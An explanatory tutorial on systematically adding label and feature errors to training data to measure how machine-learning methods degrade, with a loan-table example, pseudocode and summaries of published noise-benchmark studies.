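# How to perturb training data systematically to test the robustness of learning methods

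## What a training-data perturbation test is

A training-data perturbation test measures how much a machine-learning method depends on the quality of its training data. The tester deliberately damages copies of a dataset by known amounts, trains a new model on each copy and records how performance changes. Real datasets contain wrong labels, mistyped numbers and empty cells, but usually nobody knows how many. In a perturbation test, the tester adds the errors and records their number, kind and position, and can therefore relate a fall in performance to a specific amount of damage.

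The practice has several names. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, damaged nine datasets along six dimensions of data quality to measure the effect on fifteen common algorithms, and called this "pollution". Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, call it "corruption". Perturbation is the general word for any deliberate, controlled damage to a dataset, including the removal of values or whole rows.

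### A loan table and the basic terms

Suppose a bank keeps a table of 1,000 past loan applicants, of whom 700 repaid and 300 defaulted. Each row (a sample) describes one applicant. Ten columns hold features such as income, age, employment status and loan amount, and an eleventh holds the label, which is either "repaid" or "defaulted". The bank wants a classifier, a model that predicts a new applicant's label from the ten features.

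The table is invented, but it closely resembles the real German Credit dataset, which Budach and colleagues used. That dataset describes 1,000 loans made by a southern German bank from 1973 to 1975, with 20 features and a binary label for whether the customer kept to the contract.

The **clean dataset** is the table before any damage. The tester treats every value in it as correct but cannot prove that it is. German Credit had been in public use for years when the statistician Ulrike Grömping found inconsistencies in its coding table and issued a corrected version. Budach and colleagues had to build clean versions of several of their other datasets by hand before damaging them. Any remaining errors are present at every stage of the test, so the test measures the effect of *extra* damage.

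Two separate choices define a perturbation. The **error type** is the change made to a value, such as flipping a label from repaid to defaulted, turning an income of 42,000 into 420,000, or blanking a cell. The **error mechanism** is the rule for choosing which values to change. For example, the tester can delete incomes at random, mostly for applicants who defaulted, mostly for the self-employed, or mostly for applicants with high incomes. The error type is deletion in all four cases, but the resulting tables differ considerably, and a method that works well on one may fail on another.

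Some evidence suggests that the mechanism deserves this attention. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict which cells would be empty in 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns, using the other columns in each table. For 91% of the incomplete columns, the predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cells predicted to be empty that are empty, and recall, the share of empty cells that are predicted to be empty.) Some of that regularity may be by design, since a small child has no occupation to record. Even so, purely random gaps seem to be a poor imitation of the gaps in such tables.

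The **nominal level** is the setting the tester gives the procedure, for example "flip 20% of the training labels". The actual damage to the data can differ from that setting, so careful testers measure it separately. A **perturbation schedule** is a fixed series of levels, starting at zero, that lets the tester see the shape of a decline as well as its size. Budach and colleagues mostly used eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The **degradation curve**, the main product of the test, is a plot of model performance against the strength of the damage.

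### One pass through the test

With the loan table and label flips, a complete run goes like this.

1. The tester splits the clean table before damaging anything. An 80:20 split, the proportion that Budach and colleagues used, gives 800 applicants for training and 200 for testing. A stratified split keeps the class proportions equal in both parts, so the training set holds 560 repaid and 240 defaulted loans, and the test set 140 and 60. The 200 test rows stay untouched from now on.
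2. At level zero the tester trains a model on the clean 800 rows and scores it on the 200 test rows. That score is the left end of the degradation curve.
3. At 10% the tester goes back to the clean 800 rows, flips 80 labels at random, trains a new model and scores it on the same 200 test rows.
4. At 20% the tester flips 160 labels and does the same again, and so on to the end of the schedule.
5. The tester repeats the series with other random seeds, because one unlucky draw of 80 labels can do more harm than another. Budach and colleagues ran each configuration five times and averaged the results.

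Testing one method on one error type at eleven levels with five seeds takes 55 training runs, and comparing five methods takes 275. These runs take minutes or hours on a small table, but for large neural networks the computation required is often why testers settle for fewer levels.

A curve should also be compared with a baseline. Always predicting "repaid", whatever the features, is right for 140 of the 200 test applicants, an accuracy of 70%. If a trained model starts at 80% and falls to 70% as the data is damaged, that ten-point drop may sound mild, but the model has lost its entire advantage over the baseline. Budach and colleagues include such a majority-class baseline in their comparisons. They also report F1 averaged over the classes instead of accuracy. Accuracy can look high on unbalanced data even when the model misses the smaller class entirely.

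In a perturbation schedule, each level gets its own model, trained from scratch, so the model for 30% has never seen the copy with 20%. The word "schedule" may wrongly suggest a training *curriculum*, in which one model works through material in a planned order, often from easy to hard, and keeps what it has learned. If the tester kept training the old model on each new copy, the score at 30% would partly reflect what that model had learned from cleaner data, and the curve would probably look flatter than it should.

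"From scratch" applies to everything the method derives from the training data, including the averages for filling gaps and the scaling of numerical columns. Reusing an average income from the clean table on a damaged one gives the model information that a bank with bad records would not have. Zhu and colleagues therefore test preprocessing and training together as one pipeline.

### Where the damage goes

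The run above damages only the training set. Budach and colleagues distinguish three placements, and each corresponds to a different practical situation.

| Damaged part | In the loan example | What the tester finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Training set only | Old records contain errors; staff check new applications carefully | How much the errors spoil what the method learns |
| Test set only | The bank trained on well-checked records; new applicants fill in forms hastily | How well a finished model handles bad inputs |
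| Both sets | The same careless form produces the old records and the new applications | How well the method works where errors are a permanent condition |

Whether an experiment perturbs the training set, the test set or both can reverse its conclusion. When Budach and colleagues removed feature values from the training set only, the classifiers' F1 scores fell surprisingly little. The exception was a support vector machine, whose score dropped sharply on a dataset of telephone customers once more than half the values were missing. When values were missing only from the test set, performance fell faster and ended below the majority-class baseline. When they were missing from both sets, the incomplete test data appeared to do less harm.

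A likely reason is that each gap was marked with a placeholder outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age. A model can learn to discount the placeholder if it appears in the training data, but otherwise will treat −1 as an age. Whatever the cause, saying that a classifier is robust to missing values means little without specifying which set had the gaps.

Damaging only the training data is the natural choice for comparing *learning methods*, and "perturbation test" without qualification refers to this kind of test. Only the training data change from one damage level to the next, so a difference between two scores comes from what the models learned, apart from random variation between runs. Damaging only the test data involves no relearning, and damaging both sets mixes two effects that the tester then has to separate.

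With label errors there is a further problem, because damage to the test labels breaks the measuring instrument. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy on a two-class problem, and let the tester flip a share *p* of the test labels at random. A correct prediction still counts as correct with probability 1 − *p*, and a wrong prediction now counts as correct with probability *p*, so on average

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

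A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% when a fifth of the test labels are wrong. It loses those 16 points only because of the wrong labels, since its predictions are as good as before. When half the labels are wrong (*p* = 0.5), every model scores 50% regardless of its true accuracy.

A test set left undamaged still contains any errors that were in the original data. Budach and colleagues cite Northcutt and co-workers, who estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in the test sets they examined, and found that a small increase in such errors can change which model performs best. Damaging only the training data is also a limited guide to how a model will perform if the data it meets in use contains errors too. A bank whose new applications will contain the same errors as its old records should therefore also run the test with both sets damaged.

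### Augmentation, test-time corruption and poisoning

Other procedures also alter data deliberately and can share some code with a perturbation test, but they have different purposes and their results are interpreted differently.

*Data augmentation* alters training data to make a model better. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as distorting or combining labelled examples to generate synthetic ones. In mixup, for instance, the developer blends pairs of examples from different classes, which makes the model's predictions more stable in the space between them. AutoAugment works much like a perturbation test. A controller proposes transformations with given probabilities and magnitudes, and a model is trained on the transformed data and then scored on validation data. But AutoAugment uses the score to find alterations that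 help, while a perturbation tester fixes the alterations in advance and reports the score whether or not the model improves. An augmented dataset also typically keeps the original examples alongside the new ones, whereas in a perturbed dataset the damaged values replace the originals.

*Test-time corruption benchmarks* perturb only the test data, so they are a form of the test-only placement. ImageNet-C, the best-known example for image classifiers, is a set of deliberately degraded test pictures on which a developer can run a finished model without retraining it. For tables, the software library JENGA similarly puts errors into the data that a model receives in use. This kind of test takes far less computation than a schedule of retrained models, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it can't show the harm biased training data would do, because the training data stays clean.

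*Data poisoning* is the practice most similar to a perturbation test, since it also harms a model by damaging its training set, but it is done by an attacker. Some attackers want to lower overall accuracy, while others want to get particular cases misclassified or to plant a hidden trigger. Zhu and colleagues stress that the two practices have different constraints. A poisoner usually has to make alterations that are hard to notice, but they need not resemble any error that a clerk or a faulty sensor would make. A perturbation tester has no reason to hide the alterations, but it matters a great deal that they are realistic. The distinction is less clear when a tester looks for the worst errors that could plausibly occur, as Zhu and colleagues do, but even then the candidates are errors that ordinary data collection might produce.

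### Who needs the result

The most direct use of the test is to choose a learning method. On the German Credit data, most of the classifiers that Budach and colleagues tried held up well at first as the training features became noisier, but the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, lost more than 10% of its F1 score with only a little noise. A bank that ranked methods only by their scores on clean data would miss this.

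Developers and buyers of data-cleaning tools can use perturbation to check whether a tool repairs the right cells. This is hard with naturally dirty data because nobody knows the true values, but a tester who introduces the errors does. In the loan example, the tester can flip 160 labels, run the tool, and count how many of the 160 it restored and how many of the other 640 it wrongly changed. Training on the repaired table then shows how much performance recovers. Budach and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most benchmark datasets contain few real errors, which have little effect on performance even when nobody cleans them. Without added errors, these datasets would therefore provide almost no test of a cleaning tool.

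Other people must document robustness for a regulator or a client. Zhu and colleagues trace this demand to the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which calls for managing data-quality faults, and to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires such systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers data poisoning separately, as one of the cybersecurity duties. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

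The article does not prescribe a perturbation test. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. A degradation curve is therefore one possible piece of evidence, and arguably a partial one, because the wording of paragraph 4 suggests faults during operation at least as much as faults in the training data, and damaging the test set matches operational faults more closely.

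Article 15 does not apply yet either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that an amending law delaying it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for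 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

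## Adding errors to labels

Adding label errors changes the labels in the training data but not the features. The tester chooses how many samples to mislabel, which ones, and which wrong class each one gets, and the harm depends on all three. In the formulas below, *x* is a sample's features, *y* is its true label, *ỹ* is its label after perturbation, and *K* is the number of classes.

### Symmetric noise

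Symmetric noise, also called uniform or random noise, gives every label the same chance of being wrong and every wrong class the same chance of replacing it. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, define it with a single noise rate, here δ:

P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*) = 1 − δ if *j* = *i*, and δ/(*K* − 1) for each other class *j*.

```
for each training sample i:
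    with probability δ:  ỹ[i] = random class other than y[i]
    otherwise:           ỹ[i] = y[i]
```

Each label gets its own random draw, so a 20% setting flips an average of 160 labels among the 800 training loans, with a standard deviation of about 11. To flip exactly 160, a tester can pick 160 distinct rows at random and flip their labels.

Many programs select each label with probability *p* and redraw it from all *K* classes, including the true one. Some draws restore the correct label, so the share of wrong labels is only *p*(*K* − 1)/*K*. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives this conversion. Redrawing 40% of labels makes 36% of all labels wrong with ten classes, but only 20% with two.

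The term "symmetric noise" refers to two conventions. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls them symm-exc, where the randomly chosen label cannot be the true one, and symm-inc, where it can. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) notes that earlier work uses both. Two papers that report results at "40% symmetric noise" may therefore have trained on different proportions of wrong labels. The tester can avoid this confusion by counting the rows where the noisy label *ỹ* differs from the original label *y* and reporting that number.

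Symmetric noise imitates real mistakes poorly, according to the same survey, but it remains the main baseline in label-noise experiments. It is easy to reproduce and has only one parameter.

### Class-conditional noise and confusable pairs

Real labelling errors are usually more common in some classes than in others. A bank may seldom record a repaid loan as a default but quite often record a default as repaid. A class-conditional noise model represents this with a transition matrix *T*, in which *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a sample of true class *i* is labelled *j*. Each row adds up to 1.

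| True label | Becomes "repaid" | Becomes "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Defaulted | 0.15 | 0.85 |

```
for each training sample i:
    ỹ[i] = random class, drawn with the probabilities in row y[i] of T
```

The overall share of wrong labels is the average of the rows' error rates, weighted by class size. For the loan table it is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 5.9%, or about 47 of the 800 training labels. Reporting only "15% noise" would suggest more than double the actual share of wrong labels.

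When there are many classes, the tester may not know enough to fill in a whole matrix of flip probabilities. A common shortcut is a dictionary that maps some classes to ones that look similar. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022), for example, changes cats to dogs, deer to horses and birds to airplanes, each with the same probability. Classes without an entry keep their labels. If only three of ten equally large classes have an entry, a flip probability of 40% makes only 12% of all labels wrong.

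In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) asked experts on five datasets which pairs of classes a labeller would be likely to confuse, and swapped labels only within those pairs. The pairs included grassland and wooded grassland in satellite data on land cover, and sky and foliage in outdoor photographs, since sky shows through leaves. For bush fires graded by severity, they swapped labels between neighbouring grades, but never between days with a fire and days without one.

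```
for each training sample i whose class is in a confusable pair:
    with probability x:  ỹ[i] = the other class of the pair
```

A class that belongs to two pairs also needs a rule for choosing the partner. Brodley and Friedl used nominal levels from 0 to 40% and counted the errors that resulted. On the land-cover data, about a third of the samples belonged to classes outside every pair, and the counts were correspondingly lower than the settings:

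| Nominal level | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training set | 3.5% | 6.8% | 14.2% | 21.7% | 29.4% |

The experiment tested filters that discard suspicious samples before training. The majority filter used three different classifiers to predict the label of each training sample without having trained on it, and dropped the sample if at least two disagreed with its recorded label. At the 20% setting, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on the land-cover data without filtering and 85.0% with it, compared with 87.3% on the clean data. The filter kept 18% of the wrong labels and discarded 20% of the right ones.

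By contrast, accuracy on the fire data hardly changed at any noise level. Even with no added noise, the filters discarded almost every sample with a fire severity of 2 to 8. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the features could not separate those grades or that the original labels were too subjective. A flat degradation curve can therefore result from problems already in the dataset rather than from robustness.

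### When the classes are unequal

Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability, but it affects a small class far more than a large one. Of the 800 training loans, 560 repaid and 240 defaulted. Flipping 20% at random turns about 112 repaid loans into false defaults and 48 defaults into false repayments. There are now 304 recorded defaults, of which 37% are false, and 496 recorded repayments, of which fewer than 10% are false. The recorded share of defaults rises from 30% to 38%. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the general rule for two classes, which is that a class probability η becomes (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ when each label flips with probability ρ.

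In *On the Impact of Noisy Labels on Supervised Classification Models*, Dubel, Wijata and Nalepa (2023) flipped between 0 and 90% of labels in the majority class only, in the minority class only, in both at the same rate, or at random across the whole training set. On most of their nearly 40 benchmark datasets, it made little difference which class had its labels flipped. On the more unbalanced ones, with ratios above about 1.8 to 1, flipping labels in the minority class visibly reduced performance. The highest ratio was only 1.88 to 1, so this observation covers a narrow range that excludes the loan table, at 2.3 to 1. The effect is still notable because a given percentage of a minority class is fewer labels than the same percentage of a majority class.

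One response is to scale the noise level to the minority class's share of the samples. Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, used 14 tabular datasets with minority shares from 1.8% to 46.6%. They multiplied each of 12 settings, from 0 to 1.25, by the minority share to get the fraction of labels to flip. With 25% of samples in the minority class, a setting of 0.5 flips 12.5% of the labels. At a setting of 1, half of the recorded minority labels are false, whatever the size of the class.

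Their interpretation of the scale is less convincing. They expected settings above 1 to leave no information about the minority class, and average performance did collapse at 1.25. But a setting of 1.25 flips 58% of all labels in the almost balanced Mushroom data and just over 2% in the Trucks data. Because the same setting can produce such different error rates, a tester who uses it should also report the percentage of wrong labels.

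### Noise triggered by features or by time

A transition matrix gives all defaulters the same probability of being mislabelled. In practice the bank's errors may cluster among the self-employed, or in files from a particular branch. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) defines several ways to make errors depend on features in tables with two classes. The simplest flips a label with probability *p* if one feature has a given value, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. "Correlated" noise requires two conditions, for example being both self-employed and over 60, while "concatenated" noise requires either one. The flip probability can also differ by class.

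```
for each training sample i:
    if condition(x[i]):  p = flip rate for class y[i]
    else:                p = 0
    with probability p:  ỹ[i] = the opposite label
```

The choice between "and" and "or" considerably changes how many labels are flipped. In the hospital readmission data that Jackson and colleagues used, joining the conditions with "and" selected 12.2% of the rows, while "or" selected 61.3%. A flip rate of 30% for both classes would corrupt 3.7% of all labels with "and" and 18.4% with "or".

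Errors can also vary with the age of a record, for instance because staff typed the old ones by hand. Jackson and colleagues let the flip probability grow with the distance from a reference date:

*p*(*t*) = *p*_min + (|*t* − *t*_ref| / (*t*_max − *t*_min)) × (*p*_max − *p*_min).

```
for each training sample i:
    with probability p(t[i]):  ỹ[i] = the opposite label
```

Suppose the loan records span ten years, and the tester sets an error rate of 2% for the newest and 20% for the oldest. If the rate rises linearly with age, a five-year-old record has an 11% chance of a wrong label. The rate can also rise along an exponential or logarithmic curve, and the tester can give the newest records the highest rate if they suspect that a recent change in procedure causes errors.

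### How targeted noise compares with random noise

Jackson and colleagues used these mechanisms to build a benchmark, also called *Fault Lines*. It contains 15 tabular datasets with between 2,220 and about four million rows each. They ran 22 models on it, including support vector machines, boosted decision trees and transformers. Most of the experiments compare random flips with what they call biased noise, which corrupts the labels of 30% of a chosen subgroup, such as people in poverty or patients in a certain age range, and mostly changes them in one direction.

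Randomly flipping 30 to 40% of labels reduced the average accuracy of Robust-GBDT, a boosted-tree method built to tolerate noise, only from 85.4% on clean data to 84.3%. Its AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell further, from 83.0% to 79.0%, so accuracy alone understates the harm from the noise.

Biased noise did much more damage per label than random noise. Biased noise in roughly 7% of all labels lowered the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. Random noise in 10 to 20% of labels lowered it by about one percentage point, and even 30 to 40% lowered it by only about four. The models also ranked differently under random and biased noise.

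A likely reason is that symmetric flips preserve the more common label for every kind of patient, while biased flips can reverse it. Let *r* be the probability that a patient with given features has hypertension. With symmetric flips at 40%, the probability of a positive label becomes 0.2*r* + 0.4, which exceeds one half exactly when *r* does, so a model with enough data can still learn the correct label. Now suppose that 30% of positive labels among poor patients become negative. Their probability of a positive label becomes 0.7*r*, which exceeds one half only if *r* is above 0.71. A poor patient with a true risk of 60% is now usually labelled "no hypertension". A model that fits the data perfectly will learn the wrong answer, and more data with the same bias won't correct it.

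The 7% figure needs some care, because it depends on how the subgroup rate and the direction of the flips combine. If flips go one way only,

wrong labels overall = subgroup share × share of the subgroup in the class that flips × flip rate.

Jackson and colleagues put the overall error rate between 5.7% for the Sepsis data and 9.99% for the Voting data. These rates equal the subgroup's share of the data times 30%, regardless of how many of its labels are positive. But for the Hypertension data, they describe flipping only the positive labels of poor people, who make up 24.9% of the rows. If 40% of those people had positive labels, the overall rate would be about 3%, not 7.5%. Elsewhere they call the flip directions "predominant", which would allow some flips the other way. It seems safest to treat 7% as an upper estimate. A lower true rate would strengthen their conclusion, because fewer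 wrong labels would have caused the same harm.

Biased noise also made the models less fair. The gap between groups in true positive rates, a measure called equality of opportunity, widened by 0.216 on average. The gap in how often each group received a positive prediction grew by up to 0.143. On the Income and Public Coverage data, fairness worsened a great deal while AUC barely changed. On the Hospital Mortality data, AUC worsened a great deal while fairness barely changed.

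A tester could easily miss this in the unemployment data. Accuracy stayed near 97% throughout, about what a model would score by predicting that everyone is employed, but the gap in true positive rates reached about 0.79 for logistic regression. Some of the other fairness figures may be less dramatic than they sound. A simple neural network's gap in precision grew by 700% on the same data, but that gap may have been very small to begin with.

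Methods designed for fairness gave only partial protection, even though Jackson and colleagues specified which features the noise targeted. FairEG was the steadiest, losing between 0.8 and 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC before noise was added was about 24% below that of the boosted-tree model CatBoost. Random noise could also reduce fairness. When 30% of labels were flipped regardless of group, the gap in a support vector machine's error rates between colleges with many veterans and other colleges rose from 0.065 to 0.124. Jackson and colleagues attribute such shifts to differences in the groups' base rates, which mean that flipping labels at the same rate corrupts the rarer class more in one group than in the other.

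### Noise that depends on the individual sample

Rules about subgroups give every member of a subgroup the same risk of a wrong label. Human labellers, however, tend to mislabel hard cases, such as a blurred photograph or a borrower who repaid late and in part. Instance-dependent noise lets the probability of each wrong label depend on the sample as well as its class, P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*, *x*).

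The most common generator comes from Xia and co-workers' *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020), and *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives the full procedure for a noise rate η:

```
W = matrix of random normal numbers, one column per class
for each training sample i:
    q = draw from a normal distribution (mean η, s.d. 0.1), cut off at 0 and 1
    score = x[i] · W, leaving out the true class y[i]
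    p = q × softmax(score)      # divides q among the wrong classes
    p[y[i]] = 1 − q
    ỹ[i] = random class drawn from p
```

The features determine which wrong class a sample is likely to get, so similar images tend to be mislabeled as the same class. But the probability *q* that a sample is mislabeled is drawn at random, independently of the features. With two classes, there is only one wrong class to choose, so the procedure just flips labels at random. A tester who used it on the loan table would therefore be wrong to report instance-dependent noise.

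For two classes, the tester can instead train a helper model on part of the clean data and use it to predict a default probability *r* for samples it has not seen. Each label is then flipped with probability *c* × min(*r*, 1 − *r*), with *c* chosen to give the desired average error rate. Most of the errors then fall on borderline applicants. The helper should not be one of the methods being compared.

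The standard generator has other problems. Tabular features need a common scale first, because incomes in the tens of thousands would outweigh every other feature in the score. The cut-off at zero also raises the average rate. If the software just truncates a normal distribution centred on 10%, the average becomes about 12.9%, and a setting of zero would still flip 8% of labels. When η exceeds 50%, a wrong class can become more likely than the true one. *A Second-Order Approach* prevents this by capping the probability of each wrong class at 0.9 times that of the true class, while *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) caps *q*.

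### Letting classifiers make the mistakes

A random matrix produces errors that depend on the sample but have no recognisable cause. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu et al., 2021) uses imperfect classifiers to simulate human raters, so that errors depend on both the difficulty of the input and the skill of the rater. The tester can increase the noise by using less accurate classifiers.

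In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damage the input instead. Their method, corruption-induced label noise (CILN), imitates an annotator labeling a bad photograph.

1. Choose a corruption and a severity, such as moderate blur, and apply it to every clean input.
2. Show the corrupted inputs to a pool of different classifiers. Each returns a probability for every class.
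3. Average these probabilities. The result is a soft label, which spreads its weight over several classes.
4. If the learning method needs a single label, pick one classifier at random for each sample and record its top choice.
5. Train on the *clean* inputs with the new labels. Training on the corrupted inputs is also possible, but it perturbs features and labels together.

Suppose four classifiers give a blurred image of a dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of being a dog, and give the remaining probability to "cat". The soft label averages these, so it gives "dog" a probability of 0.55. Two of the four classifiers prefer "cat", so if the single recorded label comes from a classifier picked at random, it will be wrong half the time.

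Islam and colleagues built 90 settings in this way: 45 from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 30 from the handwritten digits of MNIST and 15 from Adult, a table of personal and income data. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5.9% to 75%. The classifiers also mislabel some clean inputs, so not all of these errors come from the corruption. An optional "clean start" keeps only the samples that every classifier labelled correctly before the corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with light artificial frost, this reduced the share of wrong labels from 10.1% to 2.8%.

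To judge realism, Islam and colleagues compared their soft labels with CIFAR10-H, which records how people disagreed about CIFAR-10 images. They measured the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then trained networks on clean images with the noisy labels and tested them on clean data, using Gu and co-workers' published labels as the comparison:

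| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Distance to human labels | Accuracy, plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters, low noise | 10.8% | 0.180 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 0.133 | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect raters, high noise | 47.8% | 0.742 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 0.486 | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
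| CILN, moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 0.507 | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The CILN labels are closer to human disagreement at similar noise rates, but only those from the mild settings are close in absolute terms. Islam and colleagues warn against using CIFAR10-H to predict how people would label severely corrupted images.

More importantly, the accuracy columns show that Co-Teaching, a training method designed to withstand wrong labels, beat plain training slightly at about 48% noise from imperfect raters but fell some 16 points behind it at nearly the same rate under CILN. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each passes the other the samples with the smallest loss, the ones whose labels it fits most easily. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), also designed to withstand wrong labels, uses the losses to split the data into probably clean and probably noisy samples, and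 ignores the labels of the noisy ones. Both methods rely on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones.

Islam and colleagues trace the failure to "attractor" classes, which receive many of the wrong labels. Under moderate pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. Wrong labels this consistent may be as easy to learn as right ones. The paper also argues that a wrong label can fit the corrupted image well, which may be true but can't fully explain failures that also occur when the networks train on clean images. The concentration of errors in a few classes therefore looks like the better explanation.

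The evidence is stronger for Co-Teaching than for DivideMix. DivideMix scored about 15 points below plain training even with 10.8% noise from raters, although Li and colleagues had reported substantial improvements over earlier methods. Its setup may not have suited these experiments. All the training runs also used CIFAR-10, and a different pool of classifiers might produce different attractors.

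### Synthetic errors and human errors

Some datasets contain real human labeling errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, which provides new human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original labels serve as the reference, so a tester can see which new labels are wrong. Other datasets, such as Clothing1M, Food101-N and WebVision, also contain natural label errors. Song and colleagues cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

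Human labelling errors are realistic for the dataset at hand, but the tester can't control how many there are. A human-labelled set supplies only one error rate, or a few, while a perturbation schedule needs a series. The results also depend on who labelled the data and what instructions they had. With synthetic noise, the tester can choose any error rate on any dataset and knows every error, but a method may do well by exploiting a regularity that real errors lack. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* adds that randomness in synthetic labels has often led to conflicting comparisons between methods. It also provides a statistical test of whether errors depend on the individual image, which a tester can apply to simulated labels too.

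The two can work together. If experts recheck a few hundred of the bank's labels, the tester can count how often each true class received each recorded label and use the proportions as a transition matrix *T*. Mixing it with the identity matrix *I*, which changes nothing, gives a whole schedule:

*T*(λ) = (1 − λ)*I* + λ*T*.

At λ = 0.5 the data has half the bank's real error rate, and at λ = 2 it has double, as long as no probability falls below zero. Scaling the error rate this way preserves the real pattern of confusion between classes, but not the tendency of hard cases to be mislabeled more often. Where human labels exist, a final run on them shows whether that omission changes the ranking of the methods.

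### Numeric targets

If the model predicts a number, such as the amount a bank will lose on each defaulted loan, the usual perturbation is to add noise to the labels, since they have no classes to flip. The noisy label is *ỹ* = *y* + ε, where ε is a random error independent of the features. Expressing the size of ε as a fraction λ of the target's spread makes noise levels comparable between datasets.

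```
s = standard deviation of y in the clean training set
for each training sample i:
    ỹ[i] = y[i] + random normal draw (mean 0, s.d. λ·s)
```

If losses have a standard deviation of €4,000, a level of 0.25 means adding errors with a standard deviation of €1,000. To imitate occasional gross mistakes, the tester can add larger errors to a small share of rows, and should then report the share of rows and the size of the errors.

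Errors that average zero are comparatively mild because they leave the average target for any given set of features unchanged, so a method that minimises squared error can recover it from enough data. Replacing negative losses with zero would raise that average and prevent the recovery. Song and colleagues also describe an instance-dependent version, *ỹ* = ρ(*x*), in which the recorded value is a function of the features. An assessor who always underestimates losses on loans for old cars would produce errors of this kind, and a model trained on those records would learn to underestimate those losses too.

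## Adding errors to feature values

When perturbing a feature, the tester chooses what share of the values to change and how much to change each one. Suppose that incomes in the loan table average €40,000, with a standard deviation of €20,000. In one test, the tester raises or lowers the incomes of 80 of the 800 training applicants by €20,000 each. In another, the tester raises or lowers all 800 incomes by €2,000 each. These are different tests, even though the average error across the 800 incomes is €2,000 in both.

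If a model separates applicants at an income of €30,000, the small errors in the second test can move only people earning between €28,000 and €32,000 across that threshold, while a large error in the first test can move anyone earning between €10,000 and €50,000. The average squared error is also ten times higher in the first test, which matters for methods that are sensitive to extreme values. However, the first test leaves 720 incomes exactly right, and a cleaning tool has some chance of finding the other 80. In the second test every income is wrong, and hardly any look suspicious.

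The term "10% noise" could refer to either test, so the tester should set and report the two controls separately. In the procedure below, *q* is the share of rows, and λ is the noise as a fraction of the feature's standard deviation, as for numeric targets.

```
s = standard deviation of the feature in the clean training set
rows = random share q of the training rows
for each i in rows:
    x[i] = x[i] + random normal draw (mean 0, s.d. λ·s)
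```

### Numeric features

Gaussian noise, the procedure just shown, imitates imprecise measurement. Other numeric errors imitate particular mistakes:

| Error type | Procedure | An income of €42,000 might become |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add a random normal draw | €43,700 |
| Outlier | Replace with a value 3 to 5 standard deviations from the mean | €118,000 |
| Wrong unit | Divide by 12, as if a clerk had entered monthly income | €3,500 |
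| Scaling error | Multiply by 10, as if a clerk had typed an extra zero | €420,000 |
| Uniform replacement | Draw any value between the column's minimum and maximum | €97,000 |

The names of error types are not standardised. In Pucktrick, a Python library that adds errors to tables, "noise" means uniform replacement, which destroys all the information in a cell, whereas mild Gaussian noise preserves most of it. "Wrong unit" is also ambiguous. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number multiplied by 10. *Extending GouDa* (Restat, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for writing "12.0 oz" instead of "12.0", which does not change the quantity but may turn a numeric column into text.

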